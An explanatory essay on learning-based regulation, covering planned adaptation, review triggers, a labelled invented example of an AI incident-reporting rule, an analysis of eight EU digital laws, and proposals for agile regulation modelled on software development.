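# Learning-Based Regulation: How Regulators Revise Their Own Rules from Evidence of Results

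## What is learning-based regulation, and why would a regulator want its rules to change?

In learning-based regulation, the regulator measures the results of its rules and revises them through a process planned in advance. The idea resembles agile development, in which developers build a product in short cycles and revise it after each release. In most regulation, by contrast, an authority writes a rule, inspectors enforce it, and it stays the same until a scandal or a new law forces a review. Prominent exceptions in the United States include the rules on air pollution, aircraft safety and medicines. More recently, legislators have put review provisions into laws on artificial intelligence, including the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

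A regulator is a public body that a legislature has charged with controlling a risky or important activity, such as banking, flying or the sale of drugs. Its staff write detailed requirements, license firms, inspect them and punish breaches. The requirements take several legal forms, which differ in how strongly they bind and how quickly they can be changed.

Suppose a country wants to stop tenants dying of carbon monoxide from faulty gas boilers. Its parliament passes a *statute* that requires landlords to keep boilers safe and allows a new agency to make rules for this purpose. The statute binds everyone it covers, and only parliament can change it. The agency then issues a *binding rule* requiring every landlord to have each boiler inspected once a year. This rule also has the force of law, but the agency can amend it alone, usually after publishing a draft, taking comments and giving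 reasons that would survive a court challenge. A *technical standard*, typically written by a committee of engineers and manufacturers, describes how the inspector should measure carbon monoxide in the flue. Firms may ignore a standard unless a law or a contract makes it compulsory, and the committee can revise it without parliament. Finally, the agency publishes *guidance* on which inspection records it will accept. Guidance formally binds nobody, and the agency can replace it in days.

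In practice, guidance carries more weight than its form implies. *Regulating into Uncertainty* (Hurwitz and Manne, 2020) describes the case of Wyndham, a hotel company that argued it had no fair notice of the data security the US Federal Trade Commission expected. The appeals court disagreed, pointing among other things to a checklist in the commission's guidebook for businesses. The paper also explains that agencies do most of the updating because statutes are even harder to amend than agency rules. A drafter who expects to get a number wrong therefore has reason to put it somewhere easier to correct than the statute.

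### Two conditions, and how to miss one of them

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched US regulation for working examples and set a strict test for what counts. *Planned adaptation* requires both a prior commitment to re-examine a rule and an organised effort to produce new evidence for that re-examination. It is easy to have only one of these. The commitment need not be a date, and a standing team of crash investigators, ready before any crash has happened, also qualifies.

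The boiler agency could change its rule without learning anything. This would happen if a new minister wanted less red tape and the agency extended the inspection interval from one year to two, when nobody had counted how many dangerous faults the annual inspections found or how many boilers turn dangerous in their second year. The agency could also learn something and leave the rule as it is. If it paid a university to study hospital admissions, the studies could show year after year that most poisonings come from portable heaters, which the rule does not cover. The reports would go on a website, but no official would have a duty to reopen the rule, and the staff who could do so would be busy drafting the next one.

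McCray and colleagues argue that the two conditions support each other. If everyone takes a rule to be permanent, there is little reason to fund research on it. Agencies and outside funders direct their research money towards decisions still to come, and the missing facts are usually too applied for scientists to pursue out of curiosity. When everyone knows a review is coming, they also know that better evidence will be wanted. This argument rests on reasoning about incentives and a handful of programmes, not on a measured effect. Still, it explains why a bare promise to "keep the rule under review" tends to produce so little, since it gives no one a reason to gather evidence.

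### What there is to learn about

A regulator can learn whether firms comply with a rule, whether the rule has its intended effect, and whether the goal or the categories were right. *Democratic Experimentalism* (Sabel and Simon, 2017) describes organisations that use indicators (measurements taken as signs of how well a rule is working) to track both compliance and the underlying goals. Discussing these figures can lead the organisations to revise the goals themselves.

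In the boiler case, the agency cannot tell from inspection certificates whether inspections save lives, because the certificates only record compliance. Deaths might be falling because households are switching to electric heating, and to rule that out the agency needs to compare these homes with homes where the rule made no difference. Deaths may also be the wrong thing to count if most of the harm comes from years of low exposure that kills nobody outright.

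Compliance is generally the cheapest of these to measure, and a regulator short of money will come to rely on it. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) reports that in English sea fishing, for example, the outcome that mattered was the state of the fish stocks, which depends on much besides enforcement. Officials could not even establish how many infringements went undetected, so they used the probability of inspection and counts of port visits and prosecutions, which describe the regulator's own activity. Baldwin and Black also conclude from cases like this that a regulator has to know how far perfect compliance would still fall short of the objective, because firms find new ways around a rule and some damaging activity was never covered by it.

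Mistakes about categories are harder to see, because every indicator built on the wrong category will look fine. American air-quality regulators first measured total suspended particulates and worried mainly about visible black smoke. According to McCray and colleagues, studies later tied ill health most strongly to smaller particles, and the regulator moved its standard to particles under 10 micrometres and later to those under 2.5. An agency that tracked only compliance with the original limit could have kept reporting success while measuring the wrong particles. Regulators can make the same mistake with new technologies. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, lists artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and synthetic biology among the fields where one name covers activities with quite different risks, so a control aimed at the name restricts some activities it shouldn't and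 misses others it should cover.

The indicators also become less reliable over time because people adapt to them, as teachers do when they teach to the test. Sabel and Simon therefore include the indicators among the things that need revising.

### Why not get it right the first time?

The standard answer is Collingridge's dilemma, which the British scholar of technology David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in the life of a technology, when control is possible, too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 designers could easily have changed it, but no one could have foreseen leaded petrol or urban smog. Decades later the damage was obvious, but whole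 economies depended on driving.

Late control is hard because technologies become entrenched. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Parson adds that people whose income depends on a technology organise politically to protect it. Rules become entrenched in much the same way. Firms buy equipment and train staff to meet them, and McCray and colleagues speculate that many firms would rather keep a badly conceived rule than face a changing one that upsets their business plans.

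Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless and recommended *corrigible* decisions instead. A decision is corrigible if mistakes in it can be found quickly and cheaply, and if the damage in the meantime is small and easy to undo. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing systems whose performance suffers little from error, and less dogmatism from experts. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but seldom discuss any of his remedies besides corrigibility. Learning-based regulation can be seen as applying corrigibility to the rule as well as to the technology.

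Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, because somebody must pay for monitoring and for the ability to change course. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, then nobody could have said what monitoring it would cost or whether it was worth the price. The errors that eventually turn up may be trivial. So a decision-maker who cannot predict anything cannot know how much to spend on corrigibility, and one who can predict a little faces a weaker form of Collingridge's dilemma. This objection seems right, and it counts against putting every rule through an elaborate review. It counts less against the selective approach that McCray and colleagues suggest, which is to use planned adaptation where the factual uncertainty is large or the stakes are very high.

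Regulation since 1980 has also gone better than the dilemma would suggest. Parson argues that new products often do harm in familiar ways, such as through combustion fumes or toxic waste, and that in those cases regulators have lagged behind and then caught up. That counts as success only if the environment can absorb the harm and nothing collapses before they catch up. The hard cases are harms that work through a newly discovered mechanism, as when chlorofluorocarbons turned out to destroy ozone, and harms that depend on how people end up using a technology. Parson thinks regulators facing such risks will have to act early on poor knowledge, and must therefore be able to tighten, loosen or redraw their controls later. The argument for planned revision is strongest here, because the alternatives are to have no rule or to adopt a rule based on a guess that then becomes hard to change.

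### The main alternatives

A regulator can avoid revising a rule by making it so general that its wording never goes out of date, such as "landlords shall keep boilers safe", but its meaning will still change over the years. According to Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, declarations general enough to be workable invite divergent and often self-interested readings. Interest groups even shape the debate on a bill to support the reading they will later press. The meaning changes case by case, and nobody has to collect evidence of what each reading achieved. Principles can work better as the fixed part of a learning scheme. Sabel and Simon give the example of a general norm such as "good water status", with provisional measures underneath it that the parties revise.

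Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a stated date unless the authority renews it. This guarantees that the question of whether to keep the rule will come up again, but not that anyone will know more by then. Hurwitz and Manne cite the American scheme that lets satellite companies carry certain network broadcasts, which was due to lapse every five years. Congress renewed it in 1994, 1999, 2004, 2010 and 2014. One scheme proves little about sunsets in general, but it shows how renewal can become routine when there is no new evidence.

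Reform also follows disasters, a pattern McCray and colleagues call "reality bites back." In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted fixes recommended by the accident investigators. Congress then made the investigators independent. This kind of reform comes only after people have been hurt, and many harms never produce a disaster. Parson observes that the benefits of innovation tend to be immediate and concrete, while its harms are diffuse and delayed. A rule that is too strict also keeps costing money without making headlines.

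### Where the idea comes from

Learning-based regulation takes its philosophy from the American pragmatist John Dewey, who wanted policies treated as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed" (quoted in Sabel and Simon). Dewey said little about which institutions would do this, and later writers have mostly worked on that question.

Ecologists made an early attempt at learning-based regulation in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), edited by C. S. Holling. Because managers could not predict how ecosystems would behave, the book treated each intervention in a forest or fishery as a chance to learn how the system responds. Parson admires the ambition but regrets that "adaptive management" became a cliché before anyone had worked it out properly. Three of Holling's colleagues, Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, later warned that when the safe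 catch is uncertain, political pressure pushes the estimate upwards, and overfishing follows despite laws against it. More data will not correct this if the people interpreting it all share the same bias.

Dorf and Sabel added comparison between places. In their model, democratic experimentalism, local bodies or firms may pursue a goal however they choose, but in return they must report their results. The central agency bases performance standards on the best practice it finds. Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen, in *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, call this a rolling-rule regime because regulators periodically rewrite the minimum standards using those reports. Regulators can compare the results of fifty local variants, which they cannot do with a single national rule, though the comparison is imperfect because the places also differ in other ways.

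Baldwin and Black started from the leading theory of enforcement, Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Under it, inspectors begin with persuasion and escalate to penalties if a firm does not cooperate. That helps a regulator respond to firms, but it doesn't help the regulator notice that the rules are wrong. In Baldwin and Black's account, "really responsive" regulators also respond to their own regime's performance and to changes around it, so assessment and modification become standing tasks alongside detection and enforcement. A modification may be as small as retuning a price formula, or it may mean switching to a different instrument or dropping the whole approach, for instance by replacing fixed emission limits with tradable permits.

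Hurwitz and Manne draw on economics and on Friedrich Hayek's view of the market as a procedure for discovering what nobody yet knows. They ask whether regulation could also make such discoveries, and their most useful addition is to distinguish rules that only adjust from rules that produce new information. A merger-notification threshold indexed to inflation adjusts automatically without producing new information. Other measures produce information for a later decision. In October 2000, the US Federal Communications Commission suspended for 60 days two rules on broadcasters' duty to offer airtime for replies, and asked stations to report what they did without them. A week later, a court ordered the rules repealed because the agency had never justified them. The most ambitious kind of rule both produces information and responds to it. Hurwitz and Manne offer the US Telecommunications Act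 of 1996 as a possible example, since Congress designed it to find out which parts of the telephone network could support competition and to withdraw regulation there, but they concede that its success is debatable.

Their model for a rule that learns is a set of traffic lights, an example borrowed from the economist Israel Kirzner. Each morning the system uses data from the previous day's traffic, including its own failures, to correct its timing. The example is appealing, but it makes learning look easier than it is for most regulators, few of whom have even one of the system's three advantages. It has a nearly complete record of what happened, a day is long enough to show whether the timing worked, and drivers can obey the new timing without buying anything or retraining anyone.

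## How does a rule that revises itself work, step by step?

Kirzner's traffic lights can correct their timing each morning because an engineer decided beforehand what to count and what to change when the count is bad. For most rules, officials have to make those decisions, preferably before the rule takes effect. Then someone has to measure the results, review and amend the rule, wait for firms to adjust, and measure again.

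Suppose a country requires AI developers to report every serious incident to a national agency within 15 days of learning of it. A serious incident is one in which an AI system contributes to a death, a grave injury or the failure of an essential service. The country and all its figures are invented.

### Goal, indicator and baseline

The agency first has to write down what the reports are for. "Improving safety" is too vague, because almost any later result would be consistent with it. A narrower goal might be that once a developer knows of a dangerous fault, nobody else should be hurt by it. If triage software misses a type of stroke in one hospital, the other hospitals using it should hear about the fault in time to protect their patients. If the agency never states the goal, reviewers will have to guess it years later, and developers and patients' groups will each guess in their own favour.

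The agency measures the share of serious incidents that repeat a fault the developer already knew about, and sets a target of 10 per cent. The number of reports would be a poor indicator because it rises when developers obey the rule, but also when more people use AI or the systems get more dangerous.

It also needs a baseline, meaning a measurement from before the rule. In the preceding year, its staff search hospital records, insurance claims and court filings and find 80 serious incidents, of which 24 (30 per cent) were repeats. Without this baseline, they could not tell whether a later figure of 20 per cent was better or worse, and they would have to reconstruct the old figure while people were already arguing about it.

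The agency should also keep its forecasts of costs and benefits. In *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, the Duke University scholars Wiener and Bennear (2019) explain why such forecasts can be wrong. An agency may change the rule after making the forecast, technology and the economy change, rules interact, and experts make mistakes. The studies they cite found both overestimates and underestimates. Keeping the forecast lets reviewers see which assumptions were wrong, which helps with both this rule and the next.

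### Collecting the data

The agency can't judge the duty to report from developers' reports alone, because any incident a developer hides is also missing from the statistics. It therefore repeats its search of hospital, insurance and court records every year. Some of the duty's harmful effects won't appear in any record, such as when a small company drops a medical product because it can't afford the reporting staff. To learn about these, the agency has to survey developers about abandoned projects and treat the answers with some suspicion.

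This work needs permanent staff. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, published in The Regulatory Review, Bennear and Wiener report that the US agencies with the best reviews had organised their data and staffing for continuous monitoring. The alternative, they write, is "a last-minute dash to produce a report by the due date."

### What sets off a review

A trigger can be a date, an event or an indicator value. Dates are the simplest. Bennear and Wiener built a database of periodic reviews across US federal agencies and interviewed staff at several of them. They found at least 20 statutes that require reviews at fixed intervals, and at least 20 that call for them "periodically" or "from time to time". Agencies carried out these reviews inconsistently. The interviews suggested that agencies were more likely to do them when a statute required it and set a definite interval,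 though Bennear and Wiener call their findings preliminary. A definite interval plausibly helps because anyone can see that an agency has missed a five-year deadline, while nobody can show that it has failed to do something "periodically".

How long the interval should be is less clear. According to Bennear and Wiener, the laws that set one seldom explain the choice. They propose that reviews should come more often the faster conditions change and the more there is to learn, and less often the more each review costs the agency and society. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew on their work for a recommendation, *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021). It lists five reasons to review a rule more often:

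- The technology, science or industry concerned is changing quickly.
- The original estimates of costs and benefits were uncertain.
- The legislature has changed the underlying statute.
- Many people have complained, petitioned or offered new evidence.
- The rule has proved hard to implement.

An agency has reason to review a rule less often when the review is burdensome or when people have invested in the belief that the rule would last. ACUS also suggests that, instead of following a fixed cycle, an agency could set only the first review date and choose the next one at each review. That suits the incident rule, because nobody knows yet how quickly reporting habits will settle. The agency promises a first review within two years.

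A scheduled review will come too late for some problems, so the agency adds an event trigger that opens a review immediately after any incident that kills ten or more people. This resembles the reform after disasters that McCray and colleagues described, except that the investigators, the data and the legal power to amend the rule are already in place. Like that kind of reform, it misses slow harms, and reviewers may be tempted to redesign the whole rule around one dramatic case.

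The third trigger is an indicator value. A review opens if repeats exceed 15 per cent of serious incidents over twelve months. Unlike a date, this triggers a review only when something seems to be wrong. But it detects only what the indicator measures, firms have a reason to keep the figure just under the threshold, and chance variation can push it over. An agency that uses all three triggers can rely on the date to catch problems the others miss.

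A trigger also needs a consequence, and it is easy to choose a bad one. Kamin's *Legislating for Good Times and Bad* describes two American failures. One was a 2003 law that required a warning whenever official projections in two consecutive years showed general revenue paying for 45 per cent or more of Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people. The president then had to propose a remedy. The warning was issued every year from 2007 to 2013, but no legislation followed. President Obama declined to submit proposals, arguing partly that the requirement was unconstitutional. Critics also thought the 45 per cent threshold meant very little, which probably contributed to the failure.

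Kamin calls this a soft alarm because it only informs. A loud alarm makes things worse until somebody acts, and a sunset clause often works this way. In 2011 Congress arranged for indiscriminate spending cuts to begin if it failed to agree on a better way to reduce the deficit. The cuts were supposed to be intolerable to both parties, but the parties still failed to agree, and the cuts stayed largely in place for three years.

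The invented agency can choose something between the two, where a trigger gives it four months to publish either a proposed amendment or its reasons for leaving the rule alone. This requirement stops the agency from quietly ignoring the question, though it can't ensure a good decision.

One argument against fixed triggers comes from *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which holds that detailed rules cannot anticipate every contingency in a complex system, and that open-ended standards, which leave regulators to decide what information justifies action, may on balance be better. This is a good reason not to limit reviews to listed circumstances, but a weaker reason to leave triggers out, because an agency can be required to review a rule when repeats pass 15 per cent and still be free to review it whenever something else worries it. The paper also notes a drawback of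 open-ended standards, which is that it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use of AI to its high-risk list or remove one.

### What did the rule cause?

In the first year under the rule, the search finds 120 serious incidents involving the developers it covers. Of these, 24 are repeats, or 20 per cent. That is above the trigger, so a review opens.

The fall from 30 to 20 per cent may not be due to the rule, because developers might have been getting better at fixing faults anyway. The agency can check this against small developers, whom the statute exempts from reporting for the first two years. In the baseline year, both groups had the same share of repeats, about 30 per cent. A year later, the small developers' share was 29 per cent. If nothing else changed differently for the two groups, the rule explains most of the improvement. That is a large assumption, since big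 companies may also have hired more safety engineers that year.

Reviews often leave this step out. In *It's Time to Think Strategically About Retrospective Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), Coglianese argues that agencies have to design reviews that can show whether a regulation caused an improvement or a harm. An agency that only compares conditions before and after a rule took effect may strengthen a useless rule or drop a useful one.

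The review also has to find out why repeats still happen, so staff go through the 24 cases. In three, the developer never reported the first incident. In five, the developer had reported it, but the agency had not yet warned anyone. In the other 16, the developer had not yet reported it but was still within the 15-day deadline, and 12 of those repeats came after the third day. A three-day deadline could therefore have prevented at most 12 repeats, provided the agency passed on each warning immediately. That would have left 12 repeats among 108 incidents, or about 11 per cent. Clearing the agency's own backlog could have prevented another five and cut the share to about 7 per cent, below the target.

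Those five cases are awkward because the agency is reviewing itself. Wiener and Bennear observe that the agency that issued a rule usually has the best data on it, the most expertise and the legal power to change it. But it also has other work to do and little wish to criticise its own decisions. ACUS suggests that an agency can assign the same people to each review of a rule, so that they build up expertise, or different people, who bring a fresh view. It can also bring in outside specialists. For the incident rule, the agency would be wise to have an outsider examine the backlog, whoever does the rest of the review.

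In the journal version of the paper, Bennear and Wiener (2021) distinguish three goals for a review: to decide whether a rule is still relevant, to improve it, and to learn about regulation more generally. American agencies have nearly always reviewed their own rules one at a time, asking whether each is obsolete and how to make it cheaper. Such a review might well shorten the incident form, but it could not show the combined burden of a developer's reporting duties or whether short deadlines work in other industries. To answer questions like these, Bennear and Wiener want governments to consider a wider range of reviewing institutions.

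### Formula or judgement

The agency could have written a revision into the rule in advance instead of choosing one later. For example, the deadline could halve automatically whenever repeats exceeded 15 per cent. In a Harvard Kennedy School seminar on his work with Bennear, *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Wiener listed the choice between automatic and discretionary adjustment among the main design questions, along with how often to review and who decides.

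Kamin argues for adjusting rules by formula. Since 1970 an American programme has extended unemployment benefits in any state where unemployment passes set thresholds. Congress created it to replace temporary schemes that it had argued over in each recession. Most US tax thresholds also rise automatically with prices. Such adjustments take effect without a new decision, are predictable, and leave little to litigate. Legislators do the hard work at the start, when they have to choose the measure and the response years before they need either.

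A rule can adjust automatically only if the relevant information will arrive as a number and the right response to it is already known. Kamin illustrates this limit with carbon trading. A government can arrange to issue more permits automatically when their price rises above what it expected, but it cannot write a formula for responding to new research on how much emissions raise temperatures. Somebody has to read that research and decide how to respond.

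The repeats in the incident example are more like the research. The same 20 per cent would have appeared if every developer had reported within a day but the agency had acted on none of the warnings. A formula would then have halved the deadline, and developers would have paid for faster reports that the agency didn't use. So the agency is right to use judgement for the deadline. It could still use a formula elsewhere, such as to raise the turnover limit for small developers in line with inflation.

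Formulas also bind legislators less than they appear to because, as Kamin points out, a majority can switch off an automatic adjustment through the same process that created it. Formulas work well when legislators are inattentive or deadlocked, but poorly when they have agreed that they want something else.

After weighing the 24 cases, the agency decides to require a short notice within three days and keep the 15-day deadline for the full report. It also hires staff to clear its backlog.

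### Getting the change through

How quickly the agency can make this change depends on where the 15 days is written. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Who decides | What it can change | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | The legislature | Anything, including the goal and the definitions | Years; the EU's AI Act took just over three, from April 2021 to June 2024 |
| Agency rule | The agency, after public comment | Whatever the statute leaves to the agency | Months at best, and years if reviews and lawsuits drag on |
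| EU delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Non-essential parts, such as annexes | Drafting time, plus three months for objections under the AI Act, which Parliament or the Council can extend by three |
| Technical standard | A committee of engineers and firms | Methods of testing and measurement | As long as the committee needs to agree |
| Guidance | The agency alone | How the agency reads the rule | Days or weeks |

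The invented parliament put the duty to report and the definition of a serious incident in the statute. It left the deadline to an agency rule and the layout of the form to guidance. So the agency can change the deadline without going back to parliament, but it has to consult.

In the United States this means publishing a draft and inviting what the law calls "data, views, or arguments". ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) explains that the agency must consider the comments, and that courts expect it to have answered any that raise a significant issue. This takes time, especially when campaigns send in thousands of identical letters or software writes the comments. White House review and court challenges may follow, and Kamin writes that such checks can slow rulemaking "sometimes to a crawl." The checks exist for good reasons. A developer might point out, for example, that it learns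 of most incidents from hospitals that take a week to report them, so the agency has to consider hospitals too. If the agency skipped the consultation, a court could throw out the new deadline.

Guidance would be quicker, but it would not formally bind anyone, so developers who met the three-day deadline would have reason to resent those who didn't.

When a rule refers to a particular edition of a technical standard, a new edition does not change the rule until the agency adopts it. An agency that doesn't hear about the new edition may go on requiring a test that engineers have abandoned. ACUS therefore advises agencies to arrange for standards bodies to tell them about revisions.

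Generally, the quicker the route, the less it can change. Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, recalls that EU legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models while the AI Act was still a draft. The original text sorted systems by intended purpose, which did not work for a model that can both write a poem and suggest a diagnosis. If the Act had already been in force, the legislators would have needed a new statute to fix it. The invented agency would have the same problem if the definition of a serious incident turned out to exclude the incidents that mattered.

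### Time to comply, and a second count

The agency gives developers six months to prepare for the three-day deadline, because they need to arrange weekend on-call staff and some will have to renegotiate contracts with the hospitals that use their systems. If the agency began measuring the results before then, its data would combine old and new practices, and it might conclude that a good revision had failed.

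The agency then repeats the same search for another twelve months, with the same definitions. If the review had also changed what counts as a serious incident, staff would need to count under both definitions for a while to compare the new figure with the old one. Either way, the agency must find another comparison group, because the exemption for small developers has ended.

The whole process takes almost four years: a year of data collection, four months of review, a year of rulemaking (an optimistic guess), six months to comply and another year of data collection. Most of the AI systems in the baseline will have been replaced by then. The agency could save some time by working faster, but the two years of data collection are hard to shorten without making the result less reliable.

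### What eight European laws contain

Schrepel, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, examined how many of these steps the EU has written into its recent digital laws. He checked eight Acts adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria in four groups. The Acts were the Data Governance Act, the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the Chips Act, the Data Act, the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act.

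| Dimension | What Schrepel looked for |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | A duty to collect data on the law's effects; real-time data; machine-readable reports |
| Triggers | Defined indicators; a timetable for review; whether review is compulsory |
| Adaptation | The legal mechanism for changes; where the Commission can act without new legislation; which parts can change; whether changes can tighten the law, loosen it or both |
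| Institutional learning | A body charged with proposing changes; who can start a revision; consultation; an impact assessment before any change |

About three-quarters of the Acts require someone to collect data on their effects, and nearly all set dates for review, typically every three to five years. The Digital Markets Act, for example, requires a review every three years, and the Chips Act every four. The Data Act provides for a single review by 2028, and the first review of the Cyber Resilience Act is not due until 2030.

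Most of the other features are rare. Only the Digital Services Act requires real-time monitoring, and only of very large platforms and search engines. Two of the eight require machine-readable reports. Only the Chips Act and the AI Act define indicators. The Chips Act's figures on venture capital and small firms' participation, among other things, go into annual reports but do not oblige anyone to revise the law. The other six use phrases such as "where appropriate" that let the Commission decide whether to act on a review.

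Six of the eight Acts place no formal limit on which parts can change, but changing their core requires the full legislative procedure. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act let the Commission amend their annexes, but not their central definitions, by delegated act. Only the AI Act has a body tasked with proposing changes, a board of national representatives that can recommend amendments. Consultation is mostly optional or limited, though the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act provide for more of it. Under all eight Acts, only the Commission can start a revision.

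Schrepel concludes that the EU has built "sensors without reflexes". That seems fair given the texts of the laws, especially about indicators. But the study covers only what the laws provide for, and the American experience with periodic review suggests that what officials actually do can differ a good deal. The finding about the Commission also reflects the EU treaties as much as these laws, since the treaties already reserve nearly all legislative proposals to the Commission.

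His demand for speed is less convincing. He objects that the Digital Operational Resilience Act allows 72 hours for incident reports, which is long enough for a developer to release an AI model worldwide and for the model to cause harm. That is a reason to want faster warnings, as the invented agency did, but not to revise the rule itself faster, because three days of data is too little to redraft a law on.

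Schrepel's most useful proposal may be to let national authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups open a review when an indicator crosses a threshold fixed in advance. In the incident example, an association of hospitals could then have demanded a review of the agency's backlog, even though the agency had strong reasons to delay one. Granting this power would be fairly safe, because the hospitals could make the agency review the rule but could not decide what it did next.

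## What does it borrow from agile product development, and where does the comparison fail?

The invented agency needed almost four years to change one reporting deadline and measure the result. A software company that releases a new version every two weeks would have changed its product about a hundred times in that period. Because of contrasts like this, former regulators, scholars and international bodies have argued that regulators should copy the way such companies work.

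### How agile development works

Software teams used to work in a fixed sequence. Analysts wrote down everything the product had to do, designers drew up a plan, programmers wrote the code, and testers checked it. Customers might first try the product two years after describing what they wanted, by which time an early misunderstanding had spread through the code.

Seventeen developers protested against this approach in the short *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* (Beck, Beedle and colleagues, 2001). They valued working software over comprehensive documentation, and responding to change over following a plan, though they still saw value in documents and plans. In the accompanying *Principles behind the Agile Manifesto*, they advised teams to deliver working software every couple of weeks to every couple of months, to welcome changed requirements even late in a project, and to regularly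 consider how they could work better.

Suppose a team is building an app for booking doctors' appointments. After three weeks, it releases a first version at a single clinic. The app can only send a request, which a receptionist types into the diary. Developers call this a *minimum viable product*, the smallest version from which they can learn something. The team learns that most patients open the app to cancel an appointment, which it doesn't allow, so the next version lets them. At the end of each cycle, the team holds a *retrospective*, a meeting about its own working methods, where testers can raise problems such as repeatedly receiving everything on the last afternoon.

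Product teams also commonly use two practices that the manifesto does not mention. In an *A/B test*, the team shows two versions to randomly chosen groups of live users and compares what they do. For example, half the patients might get a reminder one day before their appointment and half three days before, and after a month or so the team can see which group missed fewer appointments. When a release goes wrong, for instance by booking two patients into the same slot, engineers *roll it back*, restoring the previous version, often within minutes.

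Each practice has a rough counterpart in regulation.

| Practice | In software | In regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Short cycles | A new version every few weeks | A scheduled review that can lead to an amendment |
| Minimal first version | One clinic and one function | A narrow rule, guidance ahead of a binding rule, or a regulatory sandbox |
| User feedback | Usage records, complaints and interviews | Consultation, incident reports and indicators |
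| Retrospective | The team reviews how it works | The agency reviews how it drafts, consults and enforces |
| A/B test | Two versions for two groups of users | A pilot, with the other firms staying under the old rule |
| Rollback | Engineers restore the previous version | The agency suspends or repeals the rule |

### What the advocates propose

Heidi King, a regulatory economist and former acting head of the US road safety agency, makes the basic case for agile regulation in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation Must Become Agile to Remain Relevant* (2023). Companies can update a digital system in minutes, while a technical regulation can take years of research, analysis and public comment. King argues that a regulator that doesn't narrow this gap is in effect failing to protect the public from new risks. Her remedies include mixed teams that work together almost daily instead of passing a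 draft from reviewer to reviewer, and statutes that allow repeated revision. She concedes that regulation will always move more slowly than innovation.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, disputes the premise, calling the belief that rapid technological change demands equally rapid lawmaking "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". King's argument does seem incomplete, because a product can change every week without its risks changing. Most updates to a banking app, for example, don't matter to a bank regulator.

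The most detailed programme for existing agencies is the National Academy of Public Administration's *Agile Regulation* (2022), which the academy, an American non-profit body, wrote with an association of project managers that also develops courses on agile methods. It has nine tenets in four groups:

- On public need, agencies should keep track of changing conditions.
- In designing rules, they should think broadly about how to meet their goals, use innovative methods, and collaborate early and often.
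- In their internal work, they should form small teams, make their work visible, automate processes and run tasks in parallel.
- Finally, they should keep learning about the effects of their rules and about their own procedures.

The academy's proposals are limited because it seeks no change in the law. It recommends some modest practices, such as electronic signatures and boards showing who is doing what, and some more ambitious ones, such as piloting a rule before extending it. Some of its examples resemble agile more closely than others. The US Coast Guard's approach is recognisably agile, with a team of at least six people, typically including a lawyer, an economist and an environmental specialist, who stay with a rule from start to finish. But the academy also counts the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public meetings and press releases as agile, and almost every regulator probably uses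 these.

The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), a toolkit for regulators, calls for "adapt-and-learn" instead of "regulate-and-forget". It recommends review clauses, sunset clauses and experimentation clauses, the last of which let a regulator temporarily exempt someone from a rule to find out how the rule should change. In one example that comes close to a minimal first version, San Francisco chose two of twelve applicants to run shared electric scooters, with a maximum of 625 scooters for the first six months and a later cap of 2,500 if they met certain criteria. After the trial, the city issued permits to four companies, with requirements on parking and complaints that drew on the trial's results. The Forum admits that there is too little evidence to recommend many of its techniques definitively.

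Governments formally endorsed the idea in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises governments to assess rules more iteratively and allow more supervised trials. It also warns that flexibility may give officials more discretion and lead to case-by-case trade-offs, so it calls for close monitoring of outcomes and continuous public involvement. A committee must report within five years on whether the recommendation itself is still relevant. Later papers add detail to the advice, including the OECD's *Regulatory experimentation* (2024) and *Agile mechanisms for responsible technology development* (2025), which classifies agile mechanisms.

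Other advocates doubt that agencies can do much under their present powers. In *Building Agile Regulatory "Muscles"* (The Regulatory Review, 2023), Yael Kariv-Teitelbaum argues that a new mindset is not enough. Israel, whose vehicle rules rely heavily on advance approval, had to amend its regulations in 2018 before officials could exempt self-driving cars for tests. In 2022 it amended its traffic statute to let officials license commercial trials without a human driver. The detailed requirements are in a technical procedure that the regulator can easily update. Kariv-Teitelbaum acknowledges that researchers have not yet worked out which elements of agility suit regulation.

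In Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* (2023), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, proposes a new agency. He traces American regulation to the industrial management of Frederick Taylor, who believed in enforced standard methods, and argues that digital companies abandoned such methods long ago. The new agency would identify a problem, set a deadline and publish its own analysis with possible remedies. A group from industry, civil society and government would then draft a code of conduct. The agency would approve or edit the code line by line, after which it could enforce it. An advisory group would track the results and identify new problems to start the process again.

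Wheeler models his approach on how engineers agree on mobile phone standards, from 1G to 5G. That process works partly because every manufacturer wants its phones to connect. Companies have much less reason to agree on a code that would stop them from collecting profitable data, so the agency's power to edit the draft would matter a great deal.

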